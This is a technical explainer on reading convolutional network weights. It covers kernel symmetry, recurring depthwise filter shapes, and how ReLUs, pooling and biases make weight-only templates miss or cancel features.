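This LeNet has only 580 filters and 431,080 weights and biases. Its filters have 26,020 slices wider than one pixel. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a collection of trained filters, lists a DenseNet-169 for the same MNIST digits with 335,936 slices. Rafegas and Vanrell picked MNIST to judge the features by eye and left natural images to later work. The digits are grey on a plain background, so decoding this network could not have revealed a preference for colour or texture.

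### Strokes in a model that draws digits

Digits consist of strokes, yet LeNet's first layer mostly contains edges. A model with a different goal and different constraints can produce different pictures from the same data. Zeiler and Fergus (2012), in *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning*, trained a deconvolutional network on MNIST. Despite the name, this is not the deconvnet visualisation method. It is a generative model that learns, without labels, to rebuild each image from a small number of active features. For an image *v*, it looks for features *p* that minimise

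$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert R\,p-v\rVert^2+|p|_\alpha,\qquad R=F_1U_1F_2U_2\cdots F_lU_l$$

where each *F* is a convolution with learned filters, each *U* spreads a value over a small neighbourhood (unpooling), and λ sets the importance of an accurate reconstruction. The second term penalises active features.

Zeiler and Fergus force both the features and the filters to be non-negative. Each filter can then only add brightness, so it must look like a mark, such as a stroke or a dot. The model cannot learn edge filters like LeNet's, which have one positive and one negative side. Whether a model of digits learns strokes or edges may therefore depend as much on its constraints as on the digits.

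Decoding is also simpler in this model because it has no separate features in the intermediate layers and no ReLU between them. Once the unpooling weights are fixed, each top-level feature therefore corresponds to exactly one picture in pixels. But the model infers the unpooling weights anew for every image, so its pictures depend on the input image as well as the learned weights. The model also learned to reconstruct digits rather than classify them, so finding strokes in it is not evidence that a classifier relies on strokes.

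### What a kernel does to the picture beneath it

Several studies of networks for photographs examine the trained weights themselves instead of decoding them to pixels. They work with kernels, the individual slices of a filter. In these terms, a unit's weight-only template is

$$t=\sum_c k_c * t_c$$

where $t_c$ is the template of input channel *c*, $k_c$ is the kernel for that channel, and ∗ is true convolution. Each kernel therefore acts on the picture from the layer below. An averaging kernel blurs it, and the kernel −1, 0, 1 subtracts one shifted copy from another. If deep kernels mostly average, deep templates will be blurred mixtures of shallower ones.

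In the first layer, the kernels are the red, green and blue slices of the picture. In the master's thesis *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac (2025) examined these slices in VGG16 and ResNet50, two deep classifiers trained on ImageNet. An edge filter looks grey when its three slices have the same orientation, and shows a colour change, such as yellow against blue, when their orientations are opposed. Filters without a clear orientation tend to be coloured blobs.

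The balance between edges and colour depends on the training. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without labels on colour photographs, and most of the first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first went through a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, the learned filters detected edges.

### From antisymmetric to symmetric kernels

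For deeper layers, Frija-Altarac splits each 3 by 3 kernel *f* into two parts. The symmetric part $f_s$ replaces every weight with the average of all weights at the same distance from the centre. The antisymmetric part $f_a$ is whatever remains. The ratio

$$\beta^2=\frac{\lVert f_a\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

is 0 for a fully symmetric kernel and 1 for a fully antisymmetric one. Four simple kernels show what the measure captures:

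| Kernel | Rows, top to bottom | Squared length | Antisymmetric share (β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Spot detector | −1 −1 −1 / −1 8 −1 / −1 −1 −1 | 72 | 0 |
| Line detector | −1 2 −1 / −1 2 −1 / −1 2 −1 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Edge detector | −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 | 6 | 1 |

The line detector is a mirror image of itself, but it scores 0.5 because "symmetric" here means the same in every direction. The average and the spot detector both score 0, even though the average blurs a picture and the spot detector sharpens it.

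The thesis classifies kernels with β² up to 0.25 as symmetric, those with β² of at least 0.75 as antisymmetric, and the rest as mixed. It also derives the distribution of β² for random weights, which for 3 by 3 kernels is a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1.5. Under that distribution, about 40% of random kernels are antisymmetric, 57% are mixed and 3% are symmetric.

After training, antisymmetric kernels dominate the early layers of both networks and symmetric kernels dominate the deep layers, though the two networks progress differently. The symmetry in the deep layers is more surprising, because few random kernels are symmetric, while random weights already lean towards antisymmetry. The counts cover only the strongest tenth of the kernels in the strongest tenth of each layer's filters, about one kernel in a hundred. Frija-Altarac assumes that large weights matter most and that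 many filters contribute little.

In a simulation that illustrates the difference between the two types, Frija-Altarac applied the same kernel, followed by a ReLU, 100 times to a bright disc. With an averaging kernel, the disc spread out but stayed where it was. With a mixture of averaging and horizontal differences, it moved about 47 pixels to the right. With differences alone, most of the disc vanished, and a thin leading edge travelled much further.

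The thesis also describes kernels by how fast their weights vary across the grid. Any 3 by 3 kernel is a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The three smoothest patterns are the average, a left–right difference and an up–down difference. Together they account for 79% of the squared weight in VGG16's kernels and 62% in ResNet50's, compared with 33% in random kernels. When Frija-Altarac reduced every kernel to these three patterns and retrained the networks for eight rounds, VGG16 recovered 94% of its original accuracy and ResNet50 recovered 92%.

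The thesis concludes that the three patterns account for over 92% of classification performance. That wording suggests that the other six contribute less than 8%, but another experiment in the thesis contradicts this. Frija-Altarac trained VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different patterns available to its kernels. The network reached 73.0% accuracy with all nine patterns, 66.6% with only the three smoothest, and 53.5%, nearly three-quarters of the full accuracy, with only the other six. The two groups can partly replace each other, so neither group's accuracy on its own shows how much it contributes when all nine patterns are available.

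### Shared orientation within a filter

In the middle and deep layers of both networks, Frija-Altarac found that the antisymmetric parts of a filter's kernels tend to share one orientation, some pointing one way and others the opposite way. In the deepest layers this orientation is mostly vertical, so the kernels compare what is above with what is below. The thesis cites earlier work in which training on images rotated by 90 degrees also rotated the pattern, so the pattern probably comes from the photographs and not from the network's design.

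*Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) measured the similarity of kernels in a different way. It split each filter of several ImageNet networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-50, into its kernels, and calculated how much of their variance a single pattern could explain. The paper used the correlations it found to design a cheaper type of layer. In the extreme case, every kernel is a multiple of the same pattern *s*, so that $k_c=a_c s$, and the template formula becomes

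$$t=s*\sum_c a_c\,t_c$$

The filter then mixes the pictures from the layer below with weights $a_c$ and blurs or differentiates the mixture once. The weights alone would determine which pictures go into the mixture, so a picture of *s* would not show this.

Kernels in VGG16 also tend to put more weight on channels from the previous layer whose filters have the same or the opposite orientation, and less on those at right angles. If both layers use the row −1, 0, 1, the combined template is 1, 0, −2, 0, 1, a dark line between two bright ones. Aligned edge kernels can therefore produce stripes after a single step, before any more complex shape, such as a curve, appears.

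### Recurring shapes in depthwise kernels

Kernels from deep layers are easier to recognise in depthwise-separable networks, which split each convolution into two steps. The depthwise step applies a single kernel to each channel, and the pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position separately. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari et al., 2024) compared random samples of kernels from many ImageNet networks. The kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions, appeared to have no structure, whereas the depthwise kernels had clear, repeating shapes even in the deepest layers.

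To sort the kernels, Babaiee and colleagues trained an autoencoder on more than a million of each size. The autoencoder compresses a kernel to a single number between 0 and 1, then reconstructs it. Moving evenly along that range produced a continuous series of shapes, and they labelled its segments by eye. Many resembled a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one, which gives a bright spot with a darker surround. Others resembled its inverse, its first or second derivatives, or a cross.

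A kernel counted as classified if its cosine similarity to one of the reconstructed shapes was at least 0.7, after subtracting the mean. The results for networks with 7 by 7 kernels varied widely:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
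| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The threshold of 0.7 is generous, because at that similarity the standard shape explains only about half of the kernel's squared weights. Random 7 by 7 kernels would almost never reach it, so the shapes are real, but a classified kernel may still differ a good deal from its label. Babaiee and colleagues also say that more accurate models generally had more classifiable kernels. ConvMixer fits this pattern, but ConvNeXt V2 Huge, the most accurate network in the table, has a considerably smaller share of classifiable kernels than either Tiny version of ConvNeXt.

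In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, spots with a surround are most common in the early layers, crosses become more frequent later, and the last depthwise layer consists almost entirely of crosses. Babaiee and colleagues don't know why the crosses form. Adding a horizontal and a vertical bell-shaped ridge produces a similar shape, but the real crosses have a stronger centre.

EfficientNet-B4, which has 5 by 5 kernels in many layers, has far fewer crosses. One of its layers contains many solid squares in a corner of the kernel, and these appeared again when Babaiee and colleagues retrained the network from two different random starts. A larger training set hardly changed the proportions of the shapes in most networks, so a network's design seems to influence its kernels more than the photographs it is trained on.

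Frija-Altarac's figures show that smooth patterns also dominate ordinary kernels, so the impression that these kernels have no structure needs qualifying. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) also reports that filters in ResNet-RS and RegNet contain one or more prominent kernels that look like blurs, which a random sample would mostly miss. In addition, a 3 by 3 kernel has too few weights to show a ring or a cross clearly. The autoencoder did not work well at that size, so Babaiee and colleagues sorted such kernels by clustering instead.

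### Eight shapes in place of thousands

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, claimed that depthwise kernels converge on just eight shapes. They replaced every kernel in a trained network with its closest match of the form $a f+b$, where $f$ is one of a few candidate shapes, and measured ImageNet accuracy without retraining.

| Kernels in use | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
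|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% (6,624 kernels) | 86.3% (49,632 kernels) | 82.3% (11,488 kernels) |
| 50 shapes, evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 shapes, evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 selected shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random shapes | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

The evenly spaced shapes come from regular steps along the autoencoder's range. To select the eight, Babaiee and colleagues started with 50 shapes and repeatedly removed the one whose removal least reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy, then refined the best ten in a second search. Unlike a weight-only template, this selection required images and a search. The eight shapes also worked in HorNet, which was not used to choose them.

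Babaiee and colleagues describe four of the eight kernels as resembling central differences, two as first derivatives of a Gaussian, one as a difference of Gaussians and one as a narrow Gaussian. The printed weights do not always fit these labels. A central difference has two large weights of opposite sign, but the first kernel with that label has a weight of 0.94 just below the centre, −0.23 at the centre, and no other weight above 0.12 in magnitude. It mostly copies its channel, shifted by one pixel.

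They also trained networks from scratch with the eight shapes frozen, training only an added constant for each kernel and the rest of the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% after ordinary training, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8% instead of 82.3%. The frozen shapes helped considerably on small datasets. For example, a small ConvNeXt trained on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds improved from 36.3% to 66.4%. The comparison does not include a network trained with eight frozen random kernels, so it cannot show how much the particular shapes matter and how much the other layers could have compensated for worse ones.

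*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) fitted the eight shapes with discrete versions of Gaussian formulas from scale-space theory, which describes how to analyse an image at different levels of blur. Networks using these idealised kernels performed almost as well as those with the learned ones, so the exact weights seem to matter little as long as the general shape is right.

None of these kernels is a template on its own. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the depthwise kernels contain 324,576 of the network's 28 million weights, or just over 1%. Most of the others are in the pointwise steps, which determine which channels go into each mixture. Two units in the same layer can share a cross-shaped kernel and still detect different things. Telling them apart would also require decoding the pointwise weights down to the pixels.

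## What is lost when the nonlinear steps are left out?

A unit can respond strongly to edges and still have a blank weight-only template. Suppose the first layer contains the vertical-edge filter *V*, with rows −1, 0, 1, and also its exact negative, −*V*. A second-layer unit adds the two responses after the ReLU, each with a weight of 1 and at the same position:

$$z(x)=\max(V\cdot x,\,0)+\max(-V\cdot x,\,0)=|V\cdot x|$$

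The composite kernel is *V* − *V*, which is zero at every pixel, so the template doesn't show that the unit detects vertical edges of either polarity. The unit outputs 3 for a vertical edge, whether the left or right side is brighter, and 0 for a horizontal edge.

### What the template keeps

The example is an extreme case of something that happens at every ReLU, because max(*a*, 0) = ½*a* + ½|*a*|. For a second-layer unit with weights $v_c$ on the first-layer filters $w_c$, and no biases or pooling, this gives

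$$z(x)=\sum_c v_c\max(w_c\cdot x,\,0)=\tfrac12\,t\cdot x+\tfrac12\sum_c v_c\,|w_c\cdot x|$$

where $t=\sum_c v_c w_c$ is the weight-only template. The template describes the first term and leaves out the second. Replacing the image *x* with its negative, −*x*, reverses the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so

$$z(x)-z(-x)=t\cdot x$$

For such a unit, the inner product of template and image equals the response to the image minus the response to its negative. The corner detector worked out earlier gives 6 for a bright corner and 0 for a dark one, so its template correctly gives 6 for the bright corner. The detector gives 6 for both the vertical edge that fades towards the bottom and its negative, so the template gives 0 for that edge.

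Partial cancellation is harder to notice than a blank picture. If the unit in the first example has weights of 1 and 0.9, it outputs 3 for edges that are bright on the right and 2.7 for the opposite edges, but its template is *V* divided by ten. Most displays rescale each picture to the full range of grey, so this template looks identical to *V*, and a viewer would conclude that the unit detects only edges that are bright on the right.

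Trained networks contain many such pairs. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched every AlexNet filter with the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, most filters had a nearly opposite partner, far more so than among random filters. The effect weakened gradually in deeper layers. Google's InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, has them too. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, its Gabor filters almost always come with a negative version, and the next layer uses both to build units that tolerate some changes in position.

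Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs to the ReLU, which discards negative responses, so a network that needs both signs must learn two filters. They tested this by giving each filter two outputs, one for the positive part of its response and one for the negative part. The pairs then disappeared from the learned filters. On CIFAR-10, a network with this change and half as many filters and weights had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original.

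They also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of each response but discards its sign. Apart from the effect of biases, such a network responds identically to an image and its negative, so no linear template can describe any of its units. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, almost the same as with the ReLU, and its error on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower (37.2% against 38.5%). It did worse than the ReLU on ImageNet. So, at least for small photographs, a network can classify about as well using only information that weight-only templates leave out.

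### Phase invariance

The opposite-edge unit's response still depends on where the edge lies, but units that combine more filters can respond to a striped pattern wherever its stripes fall. The stripes' position within the receptive field is called their phase, and a phase shift of 360° moves them by one period. Shifting a Gabor filter's stripes by 180° gives its negative, and shifting them by 90° turns an even-symmetric filter into an odd-symmetric one.

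If the stripes have the filter's preferred width and orientation, the response before the ReLU is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the difference in phase. After the ReLU it is max(cos φ, 0). *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proves a more general version of this result, in which a rectifier acts as a filter on the phase whenever the weights before it sum to zero. Written as a sum of harmonics, the rectified cosine is

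$$\max(\cos\varphi,\,0)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\varphi+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\varphi-\dots$$

Holding the ReLU gate open keeps only the cos φ term, at twice the strength. If a unit adds the rectified responses of four filters with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the cos φ terms cancel and the template is blank, but the constant terms add up. The total response is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which varies between 1 and √2, so it never falls below about 71% of its maximum.

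Neuroscientists call this kind of unit a complex cell. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues begin with the two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel described in cat visual cortex. Simple cells behave roughly like a Gabor filter followed by a ReLU. Complex cells prefer one orientation and stripe width but respond at every phase, and Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each one pools several simple cells with different phases. A later model sums the squared outputs of two Gabor filters whose phases differ by 90°, which removes the dependence on phase because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Malik and colleagues' contour detector works the same way.

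Cadena and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in VGG-19, where a ReLU follows every convolution. For each unit, they searched by gradient ascent for a set of images that all activated it strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. To keep the images plausible, they used a model trained on photographs.

Their main results come from the fifth convolution, conv3_1, which has 256 channels and a receptive field of 24 by 24 pixels. By rewarding differences between images, they made the images 2 to 100 times as different as a search without that reward did, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. Units with random weights were much less flexible, so training must have produced most of the invariance.

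One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background regardless of the lines' position or orientation. To measure this invariance, Cadena and colleagues synthesised a larger texture and checked whether every crop of it excited the unit as strongly as the images that excited it most. Many units in the early layers came close to meeting this test. Others needed a shape in a particular place, such as a circular outline in the lower half of the receptive field, but tolerated small changes in its size and colour. Cadena and colleagues illustrate this second group with a corner detector made from two complex cells, in which each edge can shift slightly. A composite kernel for a rectified version of that detector would be blank, unlike the one for the simple corner detector.

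A phase-invariant unit responds equally to a striped pattern and to its negative, whereas any linear template gives them opposite values. Several ReLUs and two pooling layers lie below conv3_1, so its composite kernels need not be blank, but they cannot predict how phase-invariant units respond to stripes. Cadena and colleagues did not compute composite kernels, and their measurements do not show how many would be misleading. The number probably depends on the network, since they found far less phase invariance in the early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs.

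### Max pooling and biases

Max pooling causes a similar loss. For two values,

$$\max(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b)+\tfrac12|a-b|$$

and the ReLU is the special case in which *b* is zero. A weight-only template keeps the sum and drops the absolute difference. The filter (−1, 1), followed by pooling in pairs, shows the effect on three pixels, where adding the two responses gives the template (−1, 0, 1).

| Three pixels | Filter responses | Larger response | Template |
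|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later step: 0 0 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0 1 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bright line: 0 1 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark line: 1 0 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The template is correct for a single step in either position. It overestimates the response to the ramp and predicts no response to the two thin lines, although the pooled unit responds to both lines. The second error matters for handwritten digits, which are made of thin strokes.

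Biases are harmless in a linear network, where they add up to one constant. A bias before a ReLU also sets a threshold. With a bias of −2, the filter *V* gives 1 for the standard vertical edge and 0 for the same edge at half the contrast, where its template would predict half the response.

Two copies of the same filter can cancel in the template if their biases differ, even though the unit still responds. If a unit subtracts a copy of *V* with a bias of −2 from a copy with no bias, its response is max(*a*, 0) − max(*a* − 2, 0), where *a* = *V* · *x*. The response rises with contrast until it reaches 2 and then stays there, so edges with *a* equal to 1, 3 and 12 give responses of 1, 2 and 2. The unit responds only to edges that are bright on the right, but its template is blank. Biases therefore break the link between a template and the difference in the unit's responses to an image and its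 negative.

### The error in LeNet

How much these losses matter in practice depends on the network and its images. Rafegas and Vanrell measured the error for their LeNet by comparing its responses with those of the decoded filters:

$$\text{Error}=\text{mean}\,\lVert \text{CNN}(I,l,k)-I\star d_k^{\,l}\rVert^2$$

Here CNN(*I*, *l*, *k*) is the network's response to image *I* for filter *k* in layer *l*, $d_k^{\,l}$ is the decoded filter, and ⋆ is correlation. The contrast range was normalised for each image before the comparison, and the results were averaged over the whole dataset.

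| Layer | Nonlinear steps below it | Bicubic enlargement | Repeated values | Bilinear enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One max pooling | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.0022 ± 0.001 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| 5 | Two max poolings | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.013 ± 0.0055 |
| 7 | Two max poolings and a ReLU | 0.078 ± 0.056 | 0.077 ± 0.055 | 0.081 ± 0.057 |

The choice of enlargement has little effect on the error, which grows about sixfold from layer 3 to layer 5 and again from layer 5 to layer 7. Rafegas and Vanrell consider all the errors small. If the normalisation stretches the responses to a range of 0 to 1, the typical error (the square root of the mean) is about 4% of the range in layer 3, 11% in layer 5 and 28% in layer 7.

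They did not measure a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether an error of 0.078 is good. If an image's ten class scores run from 0 to 1, guessing their average for every class would give an error between 0.05 and 0.25, depending on how the scores are spread. The layer 7 templates may therefore do much better than this guess, or no better. Normalising the contrast also makes the test easier, because a template is not penalised for predicting the right pattern of responses at the wrong overall strength.

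Because this LeNet's only ReLU comes after layer 5, the figures for layers 3 and 5 measure the effect of max pooling alone. The largest increase in error comes at layer 7, which follows the ReLU but also adds another convolution, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Leaving out the ReLU can make opposite pairs cancel only in layer 7 of this network, but from the second convolution onwards in VGG-19. Rafegas and Vanrell left a closer analysis of the ReLU to future work. The errors they measured on digits do not indicate how well templates would work for a typical photograph classifier.

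### An exact template for each image

The nonlinear steps do not rule out exact templates, provided that each image can have its own. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, show that a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise affine. The possible inputs fall into regions, and within each region the network computes a fixed linear function plus a constant. For a network with *L* layers of weights, the class scores are

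$$z(x)=\underbrace{W_L\,P_{L-1}(x)\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots P_1(x)\,D_1(x)\,W_1}_{A(x)}\;x+b(x)$$

Each *W* holds the weights of one layer. Each *D*(*x*) is a diagonal matrix of ReLU gates, with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one. Each *P*(*x*) represents max pooling and has a single 1 in every row, at the position of the largest value in the corresponding pooling block. If a layer has no ReLU or no pooling, the corresponding matrix is omitted. The constant *b*(*x*) combines the biases after the gates and pooling steps that follow them have been applied.

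Each row of *A*(*x*) is the exact template of one class for the image *x*. It equals the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, so one backward pass computes it. The constant is the score minus the template's inner product with *x*. The same formula works for a hidden unit if it stops at that unit's layer.

A weight-only template replaces every *D* with the identity matrix, which is the open-gate shortcut described earlier, and every *P* with a fixed sum or average. There may be no image that opens all the gates at once. In the first example, *V* · *x* and −*V* · *x* cannot both be positive, so the two gates are never open together. The exact template is *V* for edges that are bright on the right and −*V* for edges that are bright on the left, and the two add up to the blank composite kernel. More generally, for any second-layer unit without biases or pooling, the exact templates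 for an image and its negative add up to the weight-only template, because negating the image opens the closed gates and closes the open ones.

Exact templates therefore depend on data, because *D*(*x*) and *P*(*x*) are unknown until an image has passed through the network. Like the deconvnet, they need images but no search. In principle, the complete set of templates could be derived from the weights alone, but there are far too many to print. LeNet's single ReLU layer has 500 gates and could in theory produce 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, and its two pooling layers also choose one of four values in each of 3,680 blocks. Many of these combinations are impossible, but excluding them would still leave too many.

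In a residual network, skip connections carry each layer's input around the convolution and add it to the output, so part of the template can be independent of the image. In the version Balestriero and Baraniuk analyse, the skip connections contain no ReLU. When the formula is multiplied out, one of the resulting terms contains only skip weights and no gates, so this term can be calculated exactly from the weights alone. All the other terms depend on the image.

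Balestriero and Baraniuk published exact templates for a CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane and an MNIST image of an 8. They found some resemblance to an aeroplane or an 8, and to negatives of them, but warned that templates may look incoherent even when they give a high inner product for the correct class. An exact template can also look like a digit because the input was that digit, so the resemblance does not necessarily mean that the weights store a picture of the class. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that an idealised network, able to choose every template separately within a limit on their total length, would learn copies of its training images. The template for the correct class would be a positive multiple of the image, and the others would be negative multiples of it. With ten classes, the positive copy would be nine times as strong as each negative one. Real networks fall short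 of this ideal, but the larger of two MNIST networks came closer to it than the smaller one.

Even the exact template omits the constant *b*(*x*), which changes from region to region. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained one network in four ways and tested how well it classified images with and without *b*(*x*). The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Trained with | MNIST, full formula | MNIST, template only | CIFAR-10, full formula | CIFAR-10, template only |
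|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases or batch normalisation | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases only | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation only | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

Without biases or batch normalisation, the network relies entirely on the templates and still classifies 76.0% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best CIFAR-10 network has both, and it loses more than half of its accuracy when the constant they add is removed. For such a network, a picture of the weights is incomplete even if it includes every gate.

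### Projections without an image

Leaving out max pooling removes one of the two matrices that depend on the image. This allowed Springenberg and colleagues to project units back to pixels without an image, but the results were recognisable only for the first three layers of their ImageNet network.

The three successful layers include only two spatial convolutions. The first layer has filters of 11 by 11 pixels with a stride of 4. The second has 1 by 1 filters, which mix channels but do not widen the receptive field, and the third has 3 by 3 filters. A third-layer unit therefore has a receptive field only 19 pixels wide. The fourth layer, with 5 by 5 filters and larger steps between them, brings the width to 51 pixels. Even with the third layer's narrow receptive field, the projection allowed Springenberg and colleagues to find Gabor filters there. The first layer's weights showed none, although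 most networks have them in that layer.

Springenberg and colleagues attribute the failure in higher layers to invariance, which they consider limited in lower layers. Results for VGG-19 suggest that this division is too simple. Cadena and colleagues found phase-invariant units in that network as early as the third and fourth convolutions, and in the layers they compared, tolerance to shifts tended to decrease with depth. VGG-19 has max pooling and Springenberg's network does not, which may explain some of the difference.

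Opposite filters can also cancel in the projection at any depth, even though negative values are set to zero at each ReLU. For the unit that adds the responses of *V* and −*V*, both weights are positive, so they pass through the ReLU step and the two filters sum to zero as before.

Supplying an image makes the pictures for higher layers sharp again. Springenberg and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation, a variant that also uses the image's own ReLU gates. But this sharpness may come from the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that a deconvnet applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, approximately recovers the input image if the network has max pooling and produces noise if it doesn't.

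## How do simple features combine into larger ones?

Anyone who knows what two connected units detect can interpret the weights between them. A positive weight means that the earlier feature, at that offset, is evidence for the later one, and a negative weight means that it is evidence against it. The corner detector's two slices, each with a single 1, looked meaningless as pictures. Labelling them "horizontal edge" and "vertical edge" shows that the detector looks for a horizontal edge to the right and a vertical edge below.

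Researchers at OpenAI applied this idea to InceptionV1 in a series of articles called Circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares the task to reading a program in which the variables have names, such as is_line and is_dog, but the formulas are missing. The weights supply the formulas, but they make sense only if the names are right, so one wrong name leads to a wrong reading of every connection that uses it.

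### An arch from three lines

A made-up detector for arches shows what the labels add. Suppose that the first layer has three units, each for a line three pixels long: rising (from bottom left to top right), horizontal and falling. The second-layer unit takes them at three places, two pixels apart, with these weights:

| Earlier unit | Left | Middle, one row higher | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
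| Horizontal line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The table describes an arch, with a line rising on the left, a level top and a line falling on the right. The opposite slopes count against it. If each first-layer filter has ones along its line and zeros elsewhere, the composite kernel (without an empty row at the top) is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&2&1&2&0&-1\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&-1&0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

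The kernel gives an image of the arch a score of 7 and the same arch upside down a score of −4, the same scores as applying the two layers in turn. However, the kernel makes a poor picture of the arch. When a rising and a falling line are at the same place, they cross in their middle pixel, where the weights of 1 and −1 cancel, and the arch breaks up into separate marks. The labelled table is much easier to read, but it is reliable only if someone has identified the three line units correctly.

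### Labels, factors and expanded weights

Real units have far more input channels than this. *Visualizing Weights* deals with three obstacles: hidden channels have no obvious meaning, some interactions pass through several layers, and there are too many weights to look at.

The simplest display shows the small grid of weights connecting one input channel to one output channel, between pictures of the two units. Voss and colleagues show such grids for the input channels with the largest weights. They make the pictures by feature visualisation, the Circuits researchers' name for activation maximisation, and compare them to automatic variable names. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits this pairing of pictures and kernels with giving strong visual intuition. However, the display does not test that intuition, and it omits a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues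 say they do not know how much those weights matter.

Another display combines the channels but shows a separate picture for each position in a filter. Each position has one weight per input channel, and feature visualisation can search for an image that activates that weighted combination of channels. For a unit that detects cars, the pictures show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This display fails where one position responds to several very different things, because the search returns a single picture for all of them.

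Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces the number of channels without any pictures. In its usual form, it approximates a table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version, which constrains only one of the two tables. For a filter *k*, three factors give

$$w_k(p,q,c)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{3}a_r(p,q)\,b_r(c)$$

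where each $a_r$ is a map over the positions of the filter and each $b_r$ lists how strongly the input channels contribute. With one factor instead of three, every kernel would be a multiple of the same pattern, the extreme case described earlier for correlated kernels. Voss and colleagues display the three maps as the red, green and blue of one small picture. These colours have nothing to do with colours in the image.

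The result shows where a filter's weights lie but not what they detect. For example, it revealed that in networks ending in global average pooling (which averages each channel over the whole image), the last few layers have weights in horizontal bands. These weights change mainly from top to bottom, like those Frija-Altarac found in the deepest layers of VGG16 and ResNet50.

One factorisation can also cover several units. InceptionV1's first three convolutions are called conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and the layers mixed3a, mixed3b and so on follow. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to a fine, rapidly varying pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. Olah and colleagues suggest that these units help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Voss and colleagues factorised the weights connecting six of the units to conv2d2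 and found that two factors, one for fine patterns and one for smooth ones, explained much of the weights. Each of the six units arranges the same two factors differently. The fine-pattern factor is a mixture of conv2d2 units, and the five with the most weight have strengths between 0.55 and 0.93. Feature visualisation was needed to identify the factor's members.

Factors have drawbacks that single channels don't. A factor can combine unrelated features, and it doesn't line up with the ReLU, which acts on each channel individually. Two units analysed separately also get different factors, which makes the units hard to compare.

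Expanded weights, which are gradients computed by ignoring the nonlinear steps, can simplify a connection through several layers. For example, unit 208 in mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs in mixed3a are units that distinguish black and white from colour, but their combined effect is hard to judge from the separate grids. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these inputs together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

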